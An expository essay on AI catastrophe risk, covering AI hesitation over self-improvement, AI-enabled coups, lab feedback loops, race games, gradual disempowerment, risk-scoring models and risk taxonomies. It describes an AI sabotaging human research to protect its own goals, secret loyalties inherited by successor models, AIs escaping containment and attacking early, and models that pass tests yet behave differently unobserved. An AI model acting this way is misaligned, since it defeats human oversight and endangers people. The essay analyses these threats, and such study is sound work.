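Whether an AI hesitates depends on the order in which it gains three abilities:

- recognising that a successor might have different goals
- building a better AI
- making sure that the better AI shares its goals

Salib expects AIs to understand the danger of creating a more capable system first, then become able to advance AI research, and only later learn to align such a system. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the research, and nobody has solved the alignment problem. An AI with the first two abilities but not the third would choose to wait before improving itself. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

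An AI that learned to align its successors before it could improve itself would have no reason to delay self-improvement. Salib replies that AI is likely to learn alignment first only if alignment is easier than advancing AI. People can already advance AI, so if alignment is easier, they would probably solve it soon too.

The argument's main weakness is that many improvements carry little risk of changing a system's goals. An AI could move to faster chips, use more memory, write itself a better search tool, or run temporary copies that shut down after a task. Salib answers some of these points. An AI that wants to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends would have a rival in each copy. Better hardware might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. A system that ran much faster might also develop new priorities.

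These answers don't go far enough, because an AI that refused to retrain itself could still become much more capable. It could rent faster chips without building a factory, or improve only its scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

An AI could also try small changes to itself and keep a backup. But if a change altered its goals, the new version would have no reason to restore the old one, so someone or something else would have to decide whether to do so.

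For now, companies decide when to train a new model, whatever the current one would prefer. If an AI did get its way, its caution would protect its own goals and not necessarily ours. Salib suggests such an AI might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. This would slow AI development, but people would no longer control it.

### When a few people control everything

People can also keep control of the loop and use it against everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines this danger. Anyone who seizes power today needs help from soldiers, officials and engineers, and those people can refuse. If AI systems replaced them, a leader would need far fewer willing helpers.

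They describe three routes. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone could build a *secret loyalty* into a system, so that it seems to serve its users but would side with one person in a crisis. Or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking or military planning, for itself.

Self-improvement makes secret loyalties more dangerous, because a model that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on. It also reduces the number of people who would know about a plot to insert one. Suppose 20 people have to know, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If AI does most of the work and only two people have to know, the chance falls to about 10%.

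An obedient AI offers no protection here, so Davidson and colleagues recommend rules and technical safeguards that stop AI systems from helping anyone seize power, including the head of the company that built them. They also recommend auditing the systems for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to the strongest capabilities.

That last measure involves a difficult trade-off. If one company holds all the most advanced systems, very few people have to agree to stop a dangerous change, but those people are also in the best position to abuse their power. Spreading the systems among ten companies limits what each can do to the others but makes it harder to stop a dangerous change at all ten. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so concern about one rests on the history of ordinary coups and on forecasts of AI's future abilities.

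### Two laboratories in one loop

Even if every laboratory had excellent internal controls, none would control the industry. Burtsev's reproduction number measures whether a gain grows or fades from round to round, and he extends it to groups of laboratories that learn from each other.

Take two laboratories, A and B. Within each, a gain of 1 leads to a gain of 0.7 in the next round, so on its own it would fade to 0.49 and then 0.34. But each laboratory also picks up ideas from the other, by reading its papers, hiring its staff or using its tools. Through these channels, a gain of 1 in one laboratory adds 0.4 to the next round in the other. The table of these effects is

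$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The reproduction number of the pair is the *spectral radius* of this matrix, the factor by which repeated rounds eventually multiply a gain. Here it is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. If A makes a gain of 1, the next round produces gains of 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B, a total of 1.1. The round after produces 0.65 in A and 0.56 in B, a total of 1.21. The combined gain keeps growing by 10% a round, although it would die away in either laboratory alone.

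The pair is self-amplifying only if gains flow both ways. If B learned from A but A learned nothing from B, the effect would eventually fade. When the two flows are equal, each must be above 0.3 for the pair to be self-amplifying.

If each laboratory's safety team examined only its own loop, both would find 0.7 and report, correctly, that their laboratory was not self-amplifying. To detect the joint loop, somebody would have to measure how much the laboratories learn from each other. Stopping it would mean reducing that learning or weakening the feedback inside the laboratories.

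Burtsev also simulated three ways of organising the industry:

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay around the loop | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The competing blocs reach AGI first because they put in the most effort. Open exchange then gives the shortest path to superintelligence, despite the lowest effort. But Burtsev chose all these values for illustration and changed several at once, so the results don't show that openness is more dangerous than competition. They still show that a regulator who tracked only spending could misjudge which industry was closer to a rapid transition.

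### Should a laboratory start if its rival might?

Companies often justify going ahead by pointing out that a rival will do so anyway. Conitzer tests this reasoning with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, and every process that either of them starts causes expected damage of $r$ to both. Your own result is then:

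| | Rival starts | Rival doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| You start | $1 - 2r$ | $1 - r$ |
| You don't start | $-r$ | $0$ |

Starting changes a player's result by $1 - r$, whatever the rival does. If $r$ is 1/4, both players should start, and each gains 1/2. If $r$ is 3/4, each still does better by starting, but both lose 1/2, when they would have got 0 if both held back. This is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and in the table it occurs whenever $r$ is between 1/2 and 1. If $r$ is 3/2, starting hurts the player who does it, even if the rival has already started.

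The familiar excuse makes more sense if the damage doesn't grow with the number of players who start. For example, self-improvement might either always destroy humanity or never do so, however many companies try it. The damage is then $r$ whether one player starts or both do. If $r$ is 3/2, a player whose rival has started loses 1/2 by joining in and 3/2 by staying out. If the rival holds back, the player loses 1/2 by starting and nothing by holding back. So there are two stable outcomes, one where both start and one where neither does, and both players prefer the second.

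Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If either lights one, the whole house might burn down, so each may decide to light candles if they expect the other to. He thinks habit could lead them into this absurd situation if they had always lit tiny candles safely and then only huge ones were available. AI companies are used to pushing ahead with weaker systems and may likewise expect each other to continue with more powerful ones.

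This game is more hopeful than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who trusts the other to hold back has no reason to cheat. But in this game both players see the same danger. Suppose instead that one company believes $r$ is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2. The less worried company starts whatever the other does, and in effect decides for both, because the other then does better by joining in, provided that the damage from the two doesn't add together.

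Agreement about the danger may be hard to reach. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining very different outcomes. He thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to call recursive self-improvement safe.

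The game also treats starting as a single decision. Real companies automate their research gradually, so rivals can't easily tell whether one of them has started. Conitzer notes that people could make starting a clear decision by defining a red line.

### Losing influence little by little

People could lose control gradually, without a coup or runaway self-improvement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people adopt them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people need.

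People can lose practical control over AI through a series of sensible steps. For example, a company lets AI choose its suppliers because the AI gets better prices, and its competitors do the same to avoid losing business. After a few years, AI systems negotiate most contracts with other AI systems, and managers who want to take the work back no longer have staff who know how to do it. This can happen even if every system does exactly what its owner asked. In terms of the five acts, people still have the formal right to approve and reverse changes, but using it has become too expensive.

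Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to make losses in others harder to resist. People who earn less have less money to spend on politics, and a government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies than to voters. People might therefore be unable to use the state to protect their place in the economy.

Drexler gives a reason to doubt that people would hand over every decision to AI. Competition pushes them to hand over tactical decisions, such as trades or battlefield responses, because these need to be fast. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and people can take advice from AI and still decide for themselves. Governments could also tax AI profits and pay the money to citizens, and people could use loyal AI advisers to notice early if they were losing control.

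These protections depend on people judging the advice they get, and Conitzer's bail example suggests they may defer to that advice even when they have time to think. Drexler himself warns that competition can favour AI systems whose advice is appealing over those whose advice is good. The outcome also depends on political choices. A country that pays its citizens a share of AI profits still has to make sure they can't lose that share once the government no longer needs their work.

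## How do capability, speed and control combine?

A regulator needs a way to combine capability, speed and control to justify which AI systems it inspects first. Suppose it has one inspection team and must choose between two systems. One is a frozen model that is very good at breaking into computer networks and helps anyone who asks. The other is a spam filter that retrains itself every minute with nobody watching. Most people would send the team to the first system, although the second changes faster and has weaker oversight.

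### Adding, multiplying and setting thresholds

The easiest method is to rate each factor from 0 to 10 and combine the ratings:

| | Capability | Speed of change | Weakness of control | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen hacking model | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| Self-training spam filter | 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 100 |

If the team *adds* the ratings, it will focus on the spam filter. The filter can do almost nothing, but its points for speed and weak control offset that in the total. The actual risk is still low, because fast change is only dangerous if the system can do some harm.

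*Multiplying* the ratings gives an even stranger answer. The hacking model never changes, so its speed is 0 and its risk score is also 0. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, warns that a single zero can cancel every other rating, however extreme. Starting the scale at 1 doesn't help here. If every rating goes up by one, the hacking model scores 11 × 1 × 9 = 99, still below the spam filter's 2 × 11 × 11 = 242.

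Ratings also only rank things, so a 10 needn't mean ten times as much as a 1. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on computer security, shows that multiplying ratings can give the same score to two risks that differ by a factor of almost a thousand. Multiplying probability by severity avoids this problem, because both are quantities that can double or halve.

Adding scores can work if the scales are logarithmic. Carmakers rate a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it, then add the three ranks. If each rank stands for ten times as much as the one below, adding ranks amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent.

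The third method is to set *thresholds*. The safety frameworks of AI companies mostly do this for capability, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out. Suppose a system counts as dangerous only if it scores at least 80 points, gains at least 20 points a year and has no independent checks. An unchecked system that has 79 points and gains 30 a year counts as safe today and as dangerous 12 days from now, although it will hardly have changed. The frozen hacking model never counts as dangerous. If meeting one condition were enough, the hacking model would count as dangerous, but so would the spam filter.

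Sorting risks into bands causes similar trouble. In one of Krisper's examples, one vehicle spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate the second vehicle as worse because each spill is bigger, but the first loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week. Thresholds are more useful for decisions, since a company has to decide whether or not to release a model.

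### One model with numbers

A better form gives each factor a different job. Capability mainly affects how bad a failure can be, while speed and control together affect how likely one is. If $S$ is the severity of a failure and $G$ is the oversight gap in index points, then

$$\text{expected harm} = S \times (1\% + 1\% \times G)$$

All the numbers in this illustrative model are invented. $S$ is 1 for a low-capability system and 100 for a high-capability one. Every system has at least a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, because even a frozen system can malfunction or help a criminal. Each point of oversight gap adds one percentage point to that chance.

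In the formula, speed matters only if it opens a gap, and that depends on control. The fast systems here gain 30 points a year. Without checks, the gap is 10, as in the earlier example where overseers are four months behind. With a check after every 3 points, the gap is at most 3, although the laboratory would have to finish a check about every five weeks to keep up that pace. For a system that never changes and that overseers have fully tested, the gap is 0.

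| Expected harm per year | Unchanging | Fast, checked | Fast, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| High capability | 1 | 4 | 11 |

The highly capable system that doesn't change is about nine times as dangerous as the weak one that changes fast without checks, so the regulator should inspect the hacking model first. Fast, unchecked change makes either system 11 times as dangerous as it would be if it didn't change. This adds 0.1 to the expected harm from the weak system and 10 to the expected harm from the highly capable one. Checks prevent 70% of the increase in both cases.

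### Which rankings survive?

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the rankings are worth more than the figures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that two models can disagree about the expected damage and still be useful if they agree on which safety measure helps most. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

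| Changed assumption | Low, fast, unchecked | High, unchanging | High, fast, checked | High, fast, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Each point of gap adds 0.1 percentage points | 0.02 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Each point of gap adds 5 percentage points | 0.51 | 1 | 16 | 51 |
| The chance of failure without a gap is 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 10.05 |
| Severity at high capability is 5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
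| Gaps of 5 points or less have no effect | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The highly capable system that changes fast without checks is the most dangerous in every row. This holds whatever the exact figures, because in the model capability makes failures worse, a wider gap makes failures more likely, and checks keep the gap small.

The comparison between the weak, fast-changing system and the strong, frozen one is much less robust. With the original probabilities, the strong system is more dangerous only if its failures are more than 11 times as severe. If a weak agent has access to a company's bank account, its failures might have a severity of 20 instead of 1, which would raise its expected harm to 2.2, above the frozen system's 1. The order also reverses if frozen systems hardly ever fail. So neither capability nor speed is more dangerous in every case.

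A frozen system could also be riskier than a checked, changing one. In the model, every change adds risk, but updates can also repair faults. If criminals gradually find ways around a frozen system's safeguards, its chance of failure might rise from 1% to 5% a year. Its expected harm would then be 5, compared with 4 for a system that changes fast but passes its checks.

The best remedy can also depend on how strongly the gap affects failures. For the most dangerous system, checks reduce the expected harm from 11 to 4, while restricting its access so that failures are half as severe reduces it to 5.5. But if each point of gap adds only 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm starts at 2, and checks reduce it to 1.3 while restricting access reduces it to 1. A laboratory choosing between these measures would therefore benefit most from learning the size of this effect.

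Capability may raise the chance of failure as well as its severity, because more capable systems tend to get wider permissions and may be better at hiding bad aims. If their chance of failure without any gap rose to 5%, the three figures for high capability would become 5, 8 and 15. Fast, unchecked change would still add 10 to the expected harm, but it would only triple the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that most AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. The connections are hard to model because their number grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten.

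### A weak system over time

The model compares systems at a single moment, but a weak system that improves quickly doesn't stay weak. If it starts 30 points below a dangerous level, it reaches that level in one year if it gains 30 points a year, and in two years if it gains 15.

These speeds are close to real ones. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's models, gives a pace of 15.7 points a year before Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Multiplying that pace by METR's factor of 1.9 gives about 30 points a year, although the post and METR give different dates for the change in pace.

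We can track the risk as capability rises by assuming that each point of capability multiplies severity by the same factor, so that severity rises from 1 to 100 over the 30 points. Overseers stay four months behind, so the gap is 5 points at the slower pace and 10 at the faster one.

| Time since the start | Expected harm at 15 points a year | Expected harm at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
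| 6 months | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 0.6 | 11 |
| 2 years | 6 | Above the dangerous level |

The faster system becomes riskier than the strong, frozen one after about 6 months, and the slower system does so after about 15 months. Doubling the pace cuts the time by more than half because the faster system gains capability sooner and is also further ahead of its overseers. An inspector who ranked systems once a year could miss the change in ranking.

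### When the three factors feed each other

The discussion so far has treated the pace of research as fixed, but in a loop like the one Burtsev models, greater capability increases it. When research is faster, a check that takes the same time delays more progress, and a laboratory that drops its checks removes the main limit on its pace.

Two hypothetical laboratories start with the same system, which their overseers fully understand. Without checks, the system's capability can grow by 15 points a year, plus one point a year for every point gained since the start. Overseers can examine 15 points of progress a year. The first laboratory builds only on progress they have examined, while the second doesn't wait for their review.

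| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With checks: points gained | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| With checks: further points it could have gained without them | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Without checks: points gained | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Without checks: gap at the end of the year | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| Without checks: chance of failure at that gap | 1% | 16% | 61% |

In the first year, the checks don't slow the careful laboratory, and the two laboratories look equally safe. By the third year, the careful laboratory could triple its pace by dropping its checks, so its managers have a much stronger reason to remove them now than when they introduced them. By then, the other laboratory's overseers would need four years to catch up, even if it stopped all development.

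This feedback isn't inevitable. A chip shortage could prevent a better system from speeding up research, and overseers who sped up as much as the researchers wouldn't fall behind. People could also restore the checks, although this would be harder if they had let the AI approve its own changes. Sienicki and Sienicki, who describe a similar gap between what AI can do and people's means of controlling it, add that a growing gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may still have some margin. Even a constant gap may already be unsafe.

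Few risk models include feedback of this kind. According to Jackson and colleagues, most represent a single moment, with one likely attack and one set of defences. Some use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show how each factor changes the probability of others. The arrows can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show capability raising speed and speed then raising capability. Modellers can get around this by giving each year its own copy of every factor, so capability in one year affects speed in the next, but each copy adds more numbers to estimate.

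### A fault tree for superintelligence

The model above multiplies and adds, but a catastrophe can also require several conditions to be met. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that engineers developed to study failures in systems such as nuclear power plants. The catastrophe is at the top, and each lower level shows what could cause the level above it. Causes joined by AND must all occur, while any one of the causes joined by OR is enough.

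Near the top of their tree are six conditions connected by AND:

- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
- People build a "seed" AI that is able to start the process.
- Containment fails, and the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- People's attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum didn't assign any probabilities. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe would be only 1.6%, which is why long lists of conditions can look reassuring. But the conditions may not be independent. For example, a laboratory in a hurry might neglect both containment and safe goals, making it much more likely that both fail.

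In Barrett and Baum's tree, speed appears below the six conditions, where containment can fail during either a fast or a slow takeoff. These two cases are connected by OR, so a slow takeoff isn't automatically safe. It does allow more safeguards, such as correcting the AI's goals while it is still learning, which Barrett and Baum consider impossible if the takeoff is too fast for people to intervene. In the tree, as in the numerical model, speed is dangerous because it weakens control.

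Some researchers expect that a seed AI built earlier would be easier to contain, because its weaker hardware would make it take off more slowly. But building it earlier would leave people less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

In one part of the tree, Barrett and Baum couldn't decide between AND and OR. Safe goals might require precautions both before launch and during takeoff, or either set alone might be enough. Suppose each set fails 20% of the time, independently of the other. Safety then fails 4% of the time if either set is enough, and 36% of the time if both are necessary. This ninefold difference comes from the structure of the tree, so better estimates of the two probabilities wouldn't remove it.

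Estimates are scarce. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of an AI catastrophe into only four parts, but its researchers knew of no expert estimates for them.

### Catastrophe without superintelligence

Barrett and Baum chose to study only superintelligence that arises through self-improvement, so their tree can't show whether a less capable AI could also cause a catastrophe. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argues that it could if it had the *crucial capabilities* for doing great damage, such as skill at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

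It doesn't have to be able to take over the world either. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala proposes a lower bar, a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. His four example scenarios combine capability, speed and control in different ways:

| Scenario | Capability | Speed | How people lose control |
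|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Superintelligence | An intelligence explosion | The AI escapes and gathers resources in secret |
| The gradual takeover | Narrow at first, later general | Slow | People hand over more and more work because it pays |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | A few dangerous skills | No explosion needed | Several AIs escape and attack early |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Skill at strategy and sabotage | No explosion needed | A company follows its AI adviser until nobody can stop the company |

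A "desperate AI" attacks even though it will probably fail, because its chances would be worse if it waited. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI acts first and ruins its plans. Waiting then gives it only a 6% chance, so an AI that cares only about success would act now. Even if it failed, it could do enormous damage before people contained it. More competition can therefore make an AI dangerous at a lower level of capability.

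In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala answered critics who thought AI risk depended on a long chain of events that all had to happen. He called the paths to catastrophe *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of them is enough. If there are ten independent paths and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%, and blocking one path lowers it only to 8.6%. This calculation assumes that the paths are plausible, which a long list of scenarios doesn't establish.

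He also points out that the dangerous level of a capability depends on the world's defences. Skill at designing viruses, for example, is less dangerous if vaccines arrive quickly. In the earlier example, the weak system starts 30 points below the dangerous level. If better defences raise that level by 5 points a year, the system reaches it in 1.2 years instead of one when it improves by 30 points a year, and in three years instead of two when it improves by 15. Slower progress gives defenders more time, and each improvement in defences then delays the danger for longer.

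The gradual takeover is the hardest of the four scenarios to fit into the numerical model. The systems may change slowly and overseers may understand each of them well, in which case the oversight gap stays close to zero and the formula gives the lowest possible chance of failure. But people could still lose control because they have come to depend on the systems too much to switch them off.

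## What else belongs in a complete account of the sources of risk?

If people can lose control gradually to systems their overseers understand well, then capability, speed and control don't cover every source of risk. Researchers have published dozens of lists and classifications of AI risks, and comparing the three factors with some of them shows what is missing.

### How the classifications work

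The simplest kind of account is a list, such as *The main sources of AI risk?* Dai and Kokotajlo (2019) tried to include every main source, so that if none of them occurred, most of the existential risk from AI would be gone. The list grew from 26 entries to 35 by August 2021. Some entries cause others. For example, poor coordination between countries can lead to an AI race, which leaves too little time for safety research.

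Another method is to sort harms by accountability, based on whose actions led to a harm, whether those people acted together and whether they intended it. A laboratory that underestimates its new system causes harm by mistake. A company that sells a system it knows to be unsafe may only want the profit, while a criminal who uses that system to attack a hospital wants to cause harm. If trading agents from a hundred banks together cause a market crash, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible.

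Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, combined 74 existing frameworks into a database of 1,725 risks. They asked who causes each risk, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it happens before or after the AI's release. They could classify 1,480 of the entries in this way. *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*, a blog post about their paper, gives most of the results:

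| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who causes it? | AI 42%, humans 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 37%, unclear 28% |
| When does it happen? | Before release 13%, after release 62%, both or unclear 25% |

These percentages measure what researchers write about, which may differ from what happens. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same questions to reported incidents. Of those incidents, 51% were intentional and only 2% happened before release. The 2% figure may be so low partly because companies can keep quiet about failures inside their own laboratories. The Hugging Face break-in came from an unreleased model and became public because the agents reached another company.

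*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) arranges catastrophes in a grid. The rows show how powerful the AI is, from today's narrow systems to one that has spread across the galaxy, which gives an idea of how much time people have to prepare. The columns show whose agency causes the catastrophe, and therefore whose behaviour people need to change. A wrong command to a robot army, for example, combines narrow AI with human error. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the point when AI gains global power, and then fall.

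Sienicki and Sienicki start from three possible endpoints: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence. They distinguish four ways in which the trouble could begin, namely misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competition between them. For misaligned AI, they write the risk as a function of seven variables:

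$$\rho = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)$$

$C$ is capability, $A$ is autonomy and $X$ is access to the outside world. $P$ is persistence (how long the AI's activity continues), and $S$ is strategic competence (the ability to adapt when others resist). $M$ is misalignment, and $W$ is the weakness of the safeguards. The account doesn't specify the function or assign numbers to the variables. Speed isn't one of the seven variables, but it matters in this account when capability grows faster than people's ability to control it.

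### Sorting the entries

Most of these entries fall outside the three factors or only partly within them. The table gives examples from each classification.

| Classification | Covered | Covered in part | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Kokotajlo | Too little time for safety research; goals that drift during self-modification | Poor global coordination; gradual loss of influence | Wrongly specified goals; extortion between AIs |
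| By accountability | Developers underestimate a new system | A company ignores a known danger | Criminals or states do harm on purpose |
| Slattery and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities; rules that can't keep up with AI | Races between developers | Fraud; interaction among AI systems; mistreatment of AIs that can suffer |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | A self-improving AI escapes and takes over | Companies take risks for profit | Terrorists use narrow AI to make weapons |
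| Sienicki and Sienicki | Capability; a growing gap between capability and control | Autonomy; weak safeguards | Misalignment; access; inability to recover |

Where a source of risk belongs depends on how we define control. So far, control has meant the power to propose, test, select, approve and reverse changes to a system. If it also included who may use the system, what the system can reach and how well society copes with an accident, the three factors would cover almost everything. But "weak control" could then mean a dishonest customer, a stolen password or a shortage of hospital beds, so we could no longer tell what to fix just from knowing that control was weak.

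### Holding the three factors fixed

A fairer test is to hold capability, speed and control constant and change one other thing. If the risk still varies, the three factors don't fully determine it. The cases below all involve frozen models that have passed the same tests, so differences in speed or oversight can't explain the results.

A complete account also includes what a system aims at. Dai and Kokotajlo's list of errors includes a minus sign in front of a system's goal. Suppose two companies train equally capable models to run a power grid, and one company makes this mistake in the part of the goal that covers rare emergencies. Its model learns to cause blackouts in those emergencies, but the tests don't include them, so the two models look identical until the first one happens.

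Finding the right goal wouldn't be enough either. A reader of the list imagined an indestructible box that displays exactly how much good there is in the world. Even with this box, developers wouldn't know how to build an agent that increases the true amount, because the agent might instead tamper with the camera it uses to read the display.

*Misuse* also changes the risk. Suppose one customer in 100,000 wants to build a weapon and the model is good enough to help. A company with 1,000 carefully selected customers probably has no such customer, while a company with a million has about ten. Both companies offer the same model, and because it never changes, better checks on new versions wouldn't help, but checks on customers would.

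Most misuse is less dramatic. Of the 426 incidents in the tracker that involved malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These harms are real, but they are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

*Access* matters for similar reasons. If a hospital lets a model read its medication records, a mistake by the model can mislead a nurse, but the nurse may also catch it. If the model can also change prescriptions, the same mistake can reach a patient without anyone seeing it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that read-only access prevents direct changes but can still lead to harm, because people may act on what the model tells them.

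*Interaction among many systems* is harder to see, because each system can look safe by itself. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, for an average of one failure a year. If the systems fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single fault disables it everywhere, the average is still one failure a year, but all 100 systems have a 1% chance of failing together. An inspector who visited one hospital would find the same risk in both cases.

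Systems can also affect each other directly, by passing on errors or by cooperating against people's interests, as the Hugging Face agents did when they shared their work. Only 7% of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed included risks from interaction among AI systems, which seems low now that companies run large numbers of agents together.

*Society's vulnerability* determines what happens after a failure. Sienicki and Sienicki write the chance of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent disaster as

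$$p = p_{\text{cat}} \times (1 - Q)$$

$p_{\text{cat}}$ is the chance that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, and $Q$ is the chance that humanity then avoids all three of the permanent endpoints. Suppose $p_{\text{cat}}$ is 1%. If a society with large food stores and a water supply that works without computers has a 99% chance of avoiding the endpoints, $p$ is 0.01%. If a society without these resources has a 90% chance, $p$ is 0.1%, ten times as much. A permanent loss of human influence can also happen without any catastrophe, so its probability has to be added separately.

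Vulnerability can increase even if AI doesn't improve. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a computer virus with narrow AI that can write convincing emails and adapt to many kinds of hardware, but can't improve itself. It would do more damage in a world full of connected robots than in one with only a few, so they think the threat gets worse if superintelligence takes longer to arrive while dangerous hardware spreads. This is an exception to the general rule that slower progress gives defenders more time.

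The risk varies in all five tests, so the three factors aren't its only sources. Some of the missing factors fit easily into the earlier numerical model. Access and vulnerability change how severe a failure is, while misuse and bad aims change how likely one is. Interaction among systems is harder to fit, because the model rates one system at a time.

### Catastrophe without an agent

Catastrophic AI risk can arise when a machine supplies advanced capability and people supply the planning and the understanding of power. Much of the literature is about systems that do the planning themselves. Carlsmith, for example, looked for the danger in systems that combine all three properties.

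A state's intelligence agency could have a model that is extremely good at breaking into computers and influencing public opinion but never chooses its own objectives. Officials would decide which governments to attack, when to act and when to hide, and the model would do each task and stop. If the agency gained permanent power over everyone else, the model's lack of plans of its own would make little difference to the victims.

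Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Turchin and Denkenberger mention Stuxnet, a sophisticated computer virus used as a cyberweapon, which damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges. People had chosen its target in advance, and the virus had no goals of its own.

This route to catastrophe might also become possible sooner, because it requires less from the AI. Developers may build systems with dangerous skills long before they build ones that can reliably pursue a plan for years.

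The officials and their model together form an agent with all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the argument has only moved the agency somewhere else. Where the agency is still makes a practical difference, because officials can refuse orders, and they have to talk to each other, spend money and recruit helpers, which gives investigators something to find.

The need for people to direct the AI also limits the danger. If an official can direct ten copies of the model at once, directing 10,000 copies takes 1,000 officials. An AI that plans for itself has no such limit. So although a catastrophe that people direct may be possible earlier, one that an AI directs could spread further.

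Another objection is that people have always been able to misuse powerful technology, and nuclear weapons are dangerous without any agency. But a general AI model can help with many kinds of attack, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can copy it, whereas nuclear weapons are much harder to copy. The comparison still shows that a technology can threaten civilization without having goals.

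A catastrophe might happen without any person intending harm. Turchin and Denkenberger include the case of an AI that only answers questions but recommends something that looks good and is in fact bad. Suppose such a system designs a wheat variety that gives much larger harvests, and farmers on every continent switch to it. A few years later, a new plant disease destroys the whole crop at once. The danger here comes from the quality of the answer and from how many people relied on it.

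They even include the absence of AI as a source of catastrophe, because AI might have prevented a disaster such as a pandemic. Anyone deciding whether to build a system should consider this risk of going without AI as well as the dangers that AI creates.

### Are goals a fourth factor?

Goals are the most important omission for anyone worried about AI takeover, but they may not need to be a separate factor. A modern AI system's goals emerge from training, in which an evaluator rewards some behaviour and discards the rest, rather than from developers writing them in line by line. On this view, an account of how developers select changes already covers what shapes the goals. The customer service agent began giving away refunds because refunds had earned it high ratings, so counting its goal as a separate cause would mean counting the bad evaluator twice.

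The opposing view is that selection doesn't fully determine goals, because an evaluator sees only behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour during a test. One model might report its mistakes because it has learned to be honest, and another because it has learned that testers reward confessions. Both pass, but they may behave differently when nobody is checking. Dai and Kokotajlo list "inner optimizers" as a separate danger. Training can produce a system that pursues its own objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on.

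Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 models pass the same test. Of these, 990 have good aims and a 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure, and the other ten have bad aims and a 50% chance. Someone who knows only how the models were selected would estimate each model's risk at about 0.6%. This is the right average, and it may be enough for an insurer covering all 1,000. But a company about to give one of the models control of its servers needs to know whether that model's risk is 0.1% or 50%.

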